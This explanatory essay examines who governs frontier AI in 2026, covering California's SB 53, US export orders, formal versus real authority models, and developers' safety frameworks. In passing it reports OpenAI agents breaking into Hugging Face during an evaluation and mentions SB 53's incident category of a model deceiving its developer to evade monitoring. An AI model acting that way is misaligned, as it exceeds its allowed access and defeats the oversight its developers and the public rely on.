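# Who Governs Frontier AI: Company Power and Government Authority

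## The companies, the public bodies and the decisions at stake

The governance of frontier AI concerns who makes decisions about the most capable AI systems, and by what right. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, draft a contract and help plan an experiment. A few companies build such models, most of them in the United States, and Congress has passed no statute governing how they do it. Even so, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from two models that Anthropic, one of these companies, had released days earlier.

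The most advanced AI models keep changing, so a law needs a fixed way to identify them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses computing power, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including later rounds of adjustment. A single chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about three thousand years for that, so developers run many thousands of chips at once. A company becomes a "frontier developer" under the act as soon as it starts a training run of that size, and a "large" one, with heavier duties, if its yearly revenue is also above $500 million. These definitions are in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the act in AGORA's online archive of AI laws.

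In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump instead told several agencies to devise a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A company can count the computing operations for a training run itself before starting, but it depends on officials to tell it where a classified threshold lies.

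### The companies and their models

As of late 2026, the leading American developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta competes with them through its Muse models. Insurance Journal (2026) put Anthropic's valuation in June at more than $900 billion, before it had sold any shares to the public. In January, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, estimated that Chinese developers were roughly six months behind American ones, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In July, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with the newest American models on the market and beat them on at least one independent benchmark, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

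A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which are set during training. A program feeds the model text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly wherever the prediction was off. After weeks or months of this, further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse certain requests. Almost all of the training cost comes before the model is useful. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model, so developers guard it closely.

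Most American frontier models stay on computers that the developer owns or rents. Customers send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface and get answers back without holding the weights. This arrangement, called hosted access, lets the developer monitor how people use the model, block some requests, close accounts or shut the model off. Other developers, including many Chinese ones, publish the weights. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines, and nobody can recall it, which makes it attractive to customers who worry about being cut off. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Axios after the June export order that Chinese models, especially the open ones, would be a good back-up for some uses.

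Release means letting outsiders use a model, and can range from access for a dozen chosen partners to access for anyone with a browser. Under SB 53, which uses the word "deploy", a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the main purpose is to have the third party help develop or test it. A company that uses a new model only for its own research has therefore not deployed it, however extensive that use is.

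### Six decisions

Governing frontier AI comes down to six decisions about each model.

1. Whether to train it. A company commits the money and the chips before anyone knows quite what the model will be able to do. It can also stop partway. By late September 2026 OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*.
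2. Whether to use it inside the company. A model can write code and run experiments for its makers long before a customer sees it, and it can do damage at that stage too. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the course of an evaluation.
3. Whether to release it. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, was too dangerous for general release.
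4. To whom. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of partners instead, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could use it for defence. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.
5. Whether to withdraw it. Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline in June to comply with the export order. The research firm Gartner, as Axios reported, called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.
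6. Whether to report what went wrong. The developer holds the records, so outsiders may never hear of an incident unless it tells them. The "critical safety incidents" in SB 53 include the theft of weights, if someone dies or is hurt as a result, and a model's deceiving its own developer in order to get round monitoring, if that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Companies train models and use them internally out of public view, and their open clashes with Washington in 2026 were mostly about release, access and withdrawal. For any of the six decisions, whoever has the legal right to decide may not be the one who decides in practice.

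### The public bodies

Congress could settle most of these matters by statute, but Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged in September that agreement on federal AI rules was "almost unimaginable this year". The White House directs the federal agencies and in 2026 has also dealt directly with developers over particular releases. The Commerce Department runs export controls, which restrict the technology that foreigners may receive. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service specialising in electronic communications, administers the classified tests under the June executive order. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, buys AI models for the armed forces and can set conditions on what it buys.

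State legislatures can bind developers that do business in their states, as California's did with SB 53. State attorneys general sue companies under such laws and under older consumer protection laws. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reviews chatbots and similar services before companies may offer them to the public.

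Some of these bodies are far smaller than the companies they deal with. The Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to Parekh. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI's director lost the job in April within days of getting it, the successor resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

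It is unclear who directs CAISI. Formally, it is an independent division of the Commerce Department. But two former officials told the Associated Press, which wrote the ABC News story, that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar account that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear that the center will soften its findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence.

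CAISI also has a new name. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their vocabulary (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The same office is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### Statutes, orders, contracts and promises

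What a public body can do about any of the six decisions depends on the legal instrument it has to hand.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and, in the United States, a president or governor normally signs. It binds everyone it covers, courts enforce it, and it stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. But a bill is easy to block before it becomes law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in 2024. SB 53 came a year later, and analysts for the California State Assembly described it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

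An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Presidents cannot use one to impose duties on private companies unless an act of Congress or the Constitution gives them the power, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it overturned President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The June 2026 order avoided this problem. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that it provided for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release but described developers' participation as voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) agreed that the order was voluntary in form, but pointed to how much official machinery it set up.

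An agency order, by contrast, commands a particular company or group of companies under a power that Congress has already granted. The company must obey at once, though it can go to court. Commerce issued such an order to Anthropic, restricting exports, less than two weeks after an executive order in which the president disclaimed any plan to license AI models. According to Insurance Journal, the administration had then moved to license them. An agency can also drop an order as quickly as it made it. Commerce lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treated the reversal as another sign of volatile policy.

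A contract binds only the parties that agree to it. As a big customer, the government can ask a developer for things it has no power to require, such as extra testing or a say over how the model behaves. A developer that dislikes the terms can refuse them and lose the sale. Developers rely on contracts too. Anthropic and OpenAI can cut a customer off because every customer accepts terms of service that allow it.

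The last is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires a company to make. Under President Biden, the leading developers agreed to share details of their models with the Commerce Department office that later became CAISI, and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing. In September 2026, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact. ABC News reported that by November the administration had not said how it would check whether they were complying.

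A company that breaks a promise of this sort may damage its reputation, but it breaks no law unless some other rule makes the promise binding. SB 53 makes one such promise binding. It requires large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework, which sets out the company's own rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The major developers were already publishing these frameworks before the act.

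These categories are more distinct in law than in practice. An official who makes a request may also have a say in the company's next export licence or government contract, and the company knows this when it answers.

### Two accounts of who is in charge

On 27 September 2026 the *New York Times* published "As A.I. Accelerates, Governments Are Increasingly Being Left Behind", based on interviews with more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. According to Parekh's summary, the reporters found one of the widest gaps ever between a technology and the policy for it, with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI largely left to police themselves. "There are no adults in this room," Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told the newspaper. In Washington, two members of the House had drafted a bipartisan bill in April to require safety testing, but it had made no progress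 in five months. The EU had a law, but the Commission had proposed it some 18 months before ChatGPT appeared. It largely exempts research and testing before release, so it was unclear whether the law covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

Ten weeks earlier, the technology site The Next Web had reported nearly the opposite. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the two developers had previously made themselves. The article drew on CNBC's reporting, which attributed this claim to two unnamed people. A White House official denied it to CNBC, saying that all dealings with the government were voluntary and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

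The denial is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public announcement in June that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go only to customers the administration approved. OpenAI added that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Still, the two accounts contradict each other less than their headlines do, because the *Times* was writing about laws and safety rules and The Next Web about who may use a finished model. A government may be able to delay a product launch even when it cannot pass a bill. It may also do so without telling anyone the rules. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were eager to join the administration's "trusted partner" programme, which gives members new models before the public gets them, but that there was general confusion about how it worked.

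## What it means to govern: formal and actual authority

Whether Washington or the companies decided who could use new models in 2026 depends partly on what counts as deciding. De jure authority is the legally recognised right to decide something. De facto authority is the power to decide it in practice, with or without a legal right. Both kinds of authority can vary from one decision to another, so a company may have complete authority over what it trains and much less over which foreigners it may sell to.

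Suppose a town council has the legal right to close a bridge, but none of the councillors knows anything about bridges. Every spring the town's engineer inspects the bridge and recommends keeping it open or closing it, and the council votes accordingly. The council has formal authority over the bridge, but the engineer has most of the actual authority. The councillors could legally vote the other way, but they would be overruling the only person who has inspected it. If a retired bridge-builder won a seat and inspected the bridge too, the council would regain some actual authority without any change in the law.

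Knowledge is only one source of de facto authority. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) traces de facto power to wealth, weapons and the ability to organise, and de jure power to political institutions such as elections. In its mathematical model, a few landowners face many workers, and the side with more power sets the rules of the labour market. Democracy gives the workers more de jure power, and the landowners respond by spending more on things like lobbying, bribery or armed men. In the basic version, this extra spending leaves repressive labour rules exactly as likely as before. When the model limits what landowners can do under democracy, they offset only part of the workers' gain. One historical example is the American South, where, after the abolition of slavery, landowners kept a plantation economy going by restricting workers' movement,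 taking away their votes and using violence. A new legal power over AI companies could likewise change less than its drafters expect if the companies respond by lobbying more.

### Influence, ownership and legitimacy

Influence is the ability to make a decision more or less likely without settling it. A newspaper that criticises a launch has influence over it, and so does a big customer. The boundary between influence and de facto authority is blurred. A town engineer may formally only give advice, but that advice amounts to authority if the council would almost never reject it. An outsider would have to watch many votes to find that out.

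Philosophers use the term more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most of them call a state a de facto authority if it keeps public order and its subjects generally obey it because many of them, or at least its officials, believe it has the right to rule. A company that gets its way because nobody can find a substitute for its product would not qualify. The looser sense suits frontier AI better, because a developer may give in to an official, or a customer may give in to a developer, without believing the other has any right to insist.

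Ownership is one source of formal authority. As Aghion and Tirole (1997) point out in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, owning an asset gives the owner the right to decide how to use it. But owners often have little control over what they own. Shareholders have limited control over a company's board, which may defer to the top executives, who often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny. With a frontier model, the chips it runs on may also belong to a different company. Myers West, in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (2024), stressed how few firms control the cloud computing, data and labour that large AI systems need. Such a firm has power over developers that rent its machines, but it doesn't usually choose their launch dates.

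Legitimacy concerns whether a party ought to have its power, and whether others have a duty to comply with it. A body can be effective without being legitimate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains. Hobbes held that anyone able to do a ruler's job deserves obedience, but the entry notes that most later writers have distinguished effectiveness from legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies the distinction to technology companies. Their rules about speech, visibility and opportunity work much like public rules, though no public authorised them. Adopting a "constitution" for its model can improve a company's procedures, but its claim to rule stays weak without a link to some political community. A legal right to power does not guarantee legitimacy either, since a legislature can give a power to the wrong body.

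### A model of who really decides

Aghion and Tirole modeled situations like the council's mathematically. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority." These terms correspond closely to de jure and de facto authority, except that formal authority can come from a company's charter alone.

A principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a manager, have to choose one of several projects or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for each party, so neither will pick one without learning more. Both investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent also learns either what every project is worth, with probability e, or nothing. The agent then makes a recommendation, and the principal, who has formal authority, decides.

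If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his recommendation. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The agent therefore gets his way when he is informed and she isn't. His real authority is the probability that this happens, (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the agent is.

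Suppose, for illustration, that the principal is informed with probability E = 0.2 and the agent with probability e = 0.9. The principal's choice prevails 20% of the time. The agent's choice prevails when only he is informed, which happens 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, even though he has no formal authority. In the remaining 8% of cases, neither is informed.

The principal is not being lazy. Suppose her favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his interests match hers. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she can expect

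EB + (1 − E)eαB.

With α = 0.5 this comes to 0.2B + 0.36B = 0.56B. If she rejected everything she had not checked herself, she would get only 0.2B.

Formal authority matters only when both parties are informed, because only then could either have an informed reason to overrule the other. In the example, both are informed with probability Ee, or 18% of the time. If the principal gave the agent the right to decide, and both kept investigating as hard as before, the outcome would change in at most 18% of cases.

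### Testing, disclosure and time

Suppose for now that the principal is a government with the right to approve each release, and the agent is a developer. If the government hires enough testers to raise E from 0.2 to 0.6, the developer's real authority falls from 72% to 36%. The government gains control over releases without any new legal power, which is one reason the budget of a testing body such as CAISI matters.

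There is a catch, because each side adjusts to the other. Aghion and Tirole show that the two will settle where

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E) and (1 − E)b = g_A′(e).

Here b is what the agent's favourite project is worth to the agent, and the terms on the right are the added burden on each side of investigating slightly harder. The first equation implies that the principal checks more when the stakes are high and when she has less reason to trust the agent or his knowledge. The second implies that the agent makes less effort the more often he expects her to overrule him, so closer supervision can leave him knowing less. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring for wrongs that everyone recognises in advance, such as embezzlement, where more checking simply improves behaviour. Frontier AI involves both situations. A developer that hides a theft of weights is plainly doing wrong, but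 nobody may know beforehand which safeguards a new model needs.

Under the same model, a developer has a reason to withhold information. The agent expects a fraction β of its best payoff, b, if the principal picks her favourite option. If the principal can overrule the agent, it gains from telling her more only when β is greater than e. With e = 0.9, a developer would volunteer information only if it expected the government's choice to be worth more than 90% of its own best outcome. In the basic model, an agent with the final say never loses by informing the principal, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would hold under richer assumptions. A government that gains a veto may therefore find companies less forthcoming, unless it also gains the power to demand information.

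Someone with a veto can use it to get information. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who knows that one of the serious options would harm her but not which one. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. This works only with what they call hard information, which the other side can verify. Test results that officials can reproduce count as hard information, unlike an executive's assurance. Pre-market approval, which bars a product from sale until a public body agrees, rests on similar reasoning.

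The agent also gains real authority when the principal is short of time. One supervisor with many subordinates cannot look closely at each. A product that will soon be obsolete, such as a frontier model, gets a cursory check because every week of checking uses up part of its useful life. Dividing authority among several principals can reduce the agent's real authority if each adds a veto, or increase it if the agent plays them off against one another.

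A principal can instead let the agent go ahead but keep the power to stop the project later. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Because reversing a decision causes losses, she will use this power only when she finds that the agent's choice is much worse for her than the alternative. The power to recall an AI model works the same way. Withdrawing a hosted model is more disruptive once hospitals or banks have built their work around it, and open-weight models cannot be recalled once released.

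### When the state lacks the right as well as the knowledge

Aghion and Tirole's principal hires the agent and writes the contract, so she starts with the right to decide and can give it away. The US government did not start with that right, because there is no federal statute on frontier AI. Its officials may also know little about a new model. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, observes that most of what governments know about these systems comes from what the companies have chosen to tell them. Researchers can buy a car and take it apart, but they cannot rebuild a frontier model in a university laboratory. California's SB 53 requires some disclosure, and China makes companies register algorithms and chatbots, but Hadfield found no AI-specific registration system in the United States.

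Aghion and Tirole also show that when the agent has formal authority, an informed agent does as he likes, and the principal's knowledge matters only if the agent is uninformed. The table varies the government's position, with the developer's e held at 0.9 and everyone's effort assumed constant.

| Government's position | Developer's choice prevails | Government's choice prevails | Neither informed |
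|---|---|---|---|
| Has the right to decide, E = 0.2 | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Has the right to decide, E = 0.6 | 36% | 60% | 4% |
| Lacks the right, E = 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Lacks the right, E = 0.6 | 90% | 6% | 4% |

If the government has no right to decide, tripling its chance of being informed leaves the developer's chance of prevailing at 90%. A veto would not lower that figure either if the government had no chance of being informed (E = 0). The model probably understates the value of testing by agreement, because Aghion and Tirole's informed agent knows everything, whereas outside testers sometimes find problems that a developer missed and would want to fix.

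Hadfield's remedy, which she proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, would give a government both information about the most advanced models and the right to halt their use. A developer would have to register such a model before deploying it in the country. It would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data it had used, what tests it had run and what dangers it knew of. It would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so officials could halt its use quickly by suspending the registration.

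Some of Aghion and Tirole's other assumptions fit frontier AI badly. They assume that the two parties do nothing when neither is informed, but a developer under pressure from rivals may release a model that it does not understand. Understanding also takes time, even with full access to the records. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic behind the Hugging Face incident in May but grasped its wider significance only in July.

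The chain also has more than two links. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the public relies on governments, governments on laboratories, boards on executives and users on developers, with a gap in knowledge at each step. An AI system can be one of the links. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends Aghion and Tirole's distinction to managers who consult such systems, arguing that a system can acquire real authority if it draws up the options and frames the trade-offs, even though the managers still approve the decision.

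Governments also have a source of power that the model leaves out. They control export licences and contracts, and this control can back up an official's request. Acemoglu and Robinson's broader notion of de facto power covers such leverage. Several of the cases from 2026, including the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol, raise the question of how much it mattered.

### Four tests of who governs a decision

Different parties can hold the legal right, the knowledge and the leverage, so it helps to ask four separate questions about any decision: who can make it, who can veto it, who can see it and the evidence behind it, and who can punish whoever made it.

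The distinction between making decisions and vetoing them goes back to work on companies. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps: initiation (proposing it), ratification (approving it), implementation, and monitoring, which includes measuring performance and giving out rewards. It argues that where managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, organisations survive by separating the people who approve and monitor decisions from those who propose and implement them. A developer whose mistakes would mostly harm outsiders presents a similar problem on a bigger scale, though the paper covers only private organisations that people join voluntarily.

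In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines people as accountable when they must explain their conduct to a particular forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can question them and pass judgement, and when they may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because no one may be responsible for questioning it. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, typically exposes a failure and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

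Larkmoor, an imaginary American developer, plans to launch a model on 1 March. Its chief executive picks the date and the customers. The board could stop the launch, but it knows about the model mainly from the chief executive's slides. The cloud company that runs the model can, under its contract, refuse anything that breaks its security rules. A federal laboratory tests the model for three weeks by agreement and may report what it finds, but it can't give orders. The state attorney general sees nothing before the launch but can sue later if Larkmoor has published false safety claims. A White House official who has a say in Larkmoor's next export licence calls to ask for a month's delay.

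| Test | By legal right | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Make | Board, which has delegated the choice to the chief executive | Chief executive, relying on the research staff |
| Veto | Board; cloud company, under its contract | Board and cloud company, if they learn of a problem; perhaps the official |
| See | Board; federal laboratory, under its agreement | Research staff most of all; laboratory for three weeks |
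| Punish | Board; attorney general, through the courts | Board; attorney general, if evidence comes out; perhaps the official, through the licence |

If Larkmoor moves the launch to 1 April, the chief executive will have made the decision in law, but the official, who has no legal power over it, may have settled the date. Larkmoor might already have been planning to delay the launch to fix a fault, in which case the official would not have governed the decision. Because the telephone call and the new date would be the same in both cases, only someone who knows what Larkmoor would have done without the call can tell them apart, and that may be only a few people inside the company.

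Counting vetoes does not show how much authority a regulator actually has. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often a superior overrules subordinates, but warn that subordinates do not make proposals they expect to be rejected. A regulator that has never blocked a launch may therefore be very powerful or have no power at all. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. Their example is the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers and had voiced concern about Credit Suisse for years, but never took its strongest measures before the bank collapsed in 2023. They think the most useful measure is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to order a stop. This measure would include Larkmoor's delay if the company kept an honest record of its plans.

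The launch is also only one of the decisions someone has to make about a model. Once a bank has connected Larkmoor's model to its payment system, someone must have final authority over what the model may do there. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) considers whether that should be the developer or the customer, and argues that strong developer control suits businesses' practical needs less well. Larkmoor could therefore control the launch but have little say over what the model does in the bank's payment system.

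### Does one side's gain have to be the other's loss?

People often describe companies and states as rivals for a fixed amount of power. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) compared today's technology giants with the East India Company, which had its own army, and suggested that the pre-eminence of states may be declining. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) put more weight on the different kinds of power each side has. States can still regulate markets and restrict essential inputs such as chips, but firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

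In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) reject the idea that there is a fixed amount of power. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. They sort dealings between states and AI companies into four kinds and look for political, economic and technical mechanisms in each.

- A company can weaken a state, for instance by threatening to move abroad or by keeping the details of a model secret. Their case is Meta, whose platforms Russian operatives used to interfere in the American election of 2016.
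- A state can weaken a company through fines, audits, export controls or limits on electricity and computing. The EU's digital laws are the case here.
- A company can strengthen a state by supplying surveillance or military tools, or simply by making the economy grow. Singh and Reuel point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that censors politically sensitive subjects as the government requires and whose models Chinese public bodies have adopted.
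- A state can strengthen a company with subsidies, lighter rules or priority access to chips and energy. The example is President Trump's policy in 2025, including support for Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure.

The cases vary in strength. In Meta's case, foreign agents exploited a social network, and Singh and Reuel concede that it is hard to tell a company that undermines a state from one that others merely use to do so. They describe the Stargate investment as led by the private sector, so the government contributed more endorsement and deregulation than money. DeepSeek is the clearest counterexample to the fixed-amount view because the company gained users and prestige while the Chinese state gained tools for administration and surveillance, though the people under surveillance did not share in these gains.

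The assumption of rivalry is more accurate for a single decision. If a government gains a veto over launches, developers lose the freedom to launch as they please. But one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. In the table of probabilities, a government that has the right to decide and raises E from 0.2 to 0.6 gains 40 percentage points, while the developer loses only 36. The other four come from cases in which neither side previously knew what to do.

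A developer can benefit from losing control. Suppose it understands its own model poorly, with e = 0.4, and would get 60% of its best outcome if the government chose, so that β = 0.6. As E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the developer's real authority halves, from 32% to 16%. But its expected benefit before costs, Eβb + (1 − E)eb, rises from 0.44b to 0.52b, assuming it investigates as hard as before. This developer might therefore welcome expert government testers, while one with e = 0.9 and the same β would lose from the change and might resist them.

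Singh and Reuel offer no way to measure changes in power and acknowledge that their four categories capture only first effects. A government that relies on a company's surveillance tools may gain power at first but later be unable to govern without them. An army that adopts a company's model could fight better but lose the ability to refuse the company's terms.

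## What the companies decide by themselves

American developers still make two of the six decisions almost entirely alone: whether to train a model and whether to use it inside the company. They also mostly decide what outsiders learn when something goes wrong. They largely controlled release, access and withdrawal too until June 2026, when the federal government began to take part in some cases.

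OpenAI showed in August how much freedom a developer has over training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run. It was worried by the break-in at Hugging Face in July and by early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be able to mount serious cyberattacks. OpenAI says that the pause was its own choice and that its staff reviewed the stopped work item by item to decide what could restart.

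Companies' internal use of their models gets little outside attention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed in public. Because the 30 days start when the company makes that determination, the model may have been in use for weeks before outsiders read about it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires internal approval before what it calls high-risk internal deployment, but not before further development of the same model.

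A developer can also retire any model it hosts at any time, although Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after a government order. Without such an order, the main written rules on all these matters are in the developer's own safety framework.

### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a list of risks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which was in force when it assessed Astra, OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it can describe a plausible path to severe harm and can measure the relevant ability in a model. The danger must also be new compared with what the tools of 2021 made possible, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three such risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that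 improves AI. An attack on one hospital would be far too small to qualify, and the company leaves harms of that size to its other policies.

Each risk has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. For cyberattacks, a High model can, for example, automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A Critical one can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, vital systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

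The thresholds determine the safeguards. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified them. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, which top management can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process.

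Astra tested the halt rule. OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might be Critical for cyberattacks, and its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. Between those dates, some training and testing continued under OpenAI's strictest security rules, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. Whether this complied with the halt rule depends on whether those security rules met a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself defines.

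Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for models that could sabotage important work, and for automated research. The company counts the research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double the rate expected without AI's help, with automation a plausible and substantial cause and further acceleration likely. Double the rate means two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the effective scale of models would grow 3 × 3 = 9 times, so a year at double the rate would bring growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

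Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls that each level required. Anthropic now asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is under control. Its experts set out their reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the shareholders, only afterwards. However, the board and the trust must both approve any decision that rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same dangers anyway.

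Google DeepMind tests its models for "Critical Capability Levels" and sets alert thresholds below them for early warning. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before outsiders can use it. The "appropriate governance function" then decides, but the company's Frontier Safety Framework does not identify who performs this function. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, called the governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with little external accountability.

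The three companies' rules for AI that speeds up AI research differ considerably.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Highest threshold | Replaces all research staff, or progress at double the rate | Superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Replaces any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
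| Main response | Better security, full logging of AI development, published risk reports | Halt development until the company has specified safeguards | Very strong security; safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Top management, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | "Appropriate governance function" |

A sustained doubling of the pace could cross Anthropic's threshold but would fall well short of OpenAI's, which requires roughly five times the pace of 2024. As written, OpenAI's response is much stricter.

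### Changing the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give outsiders advance notice. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and sends the new version to its "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

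Anthropic made the biggest change to its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced this with promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. In other circumstances it "would strongly consider" pausing.

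Anthropic's reason was that a careful developer that stops alone may lose its ability to do safety research and leave the least careful developers to set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's argument is coherent, but the new promises are weakest in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay, because it would have neither a clear lead nor evidence that everyone else was being careful. The company also acknowledges that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell which situation it is in.

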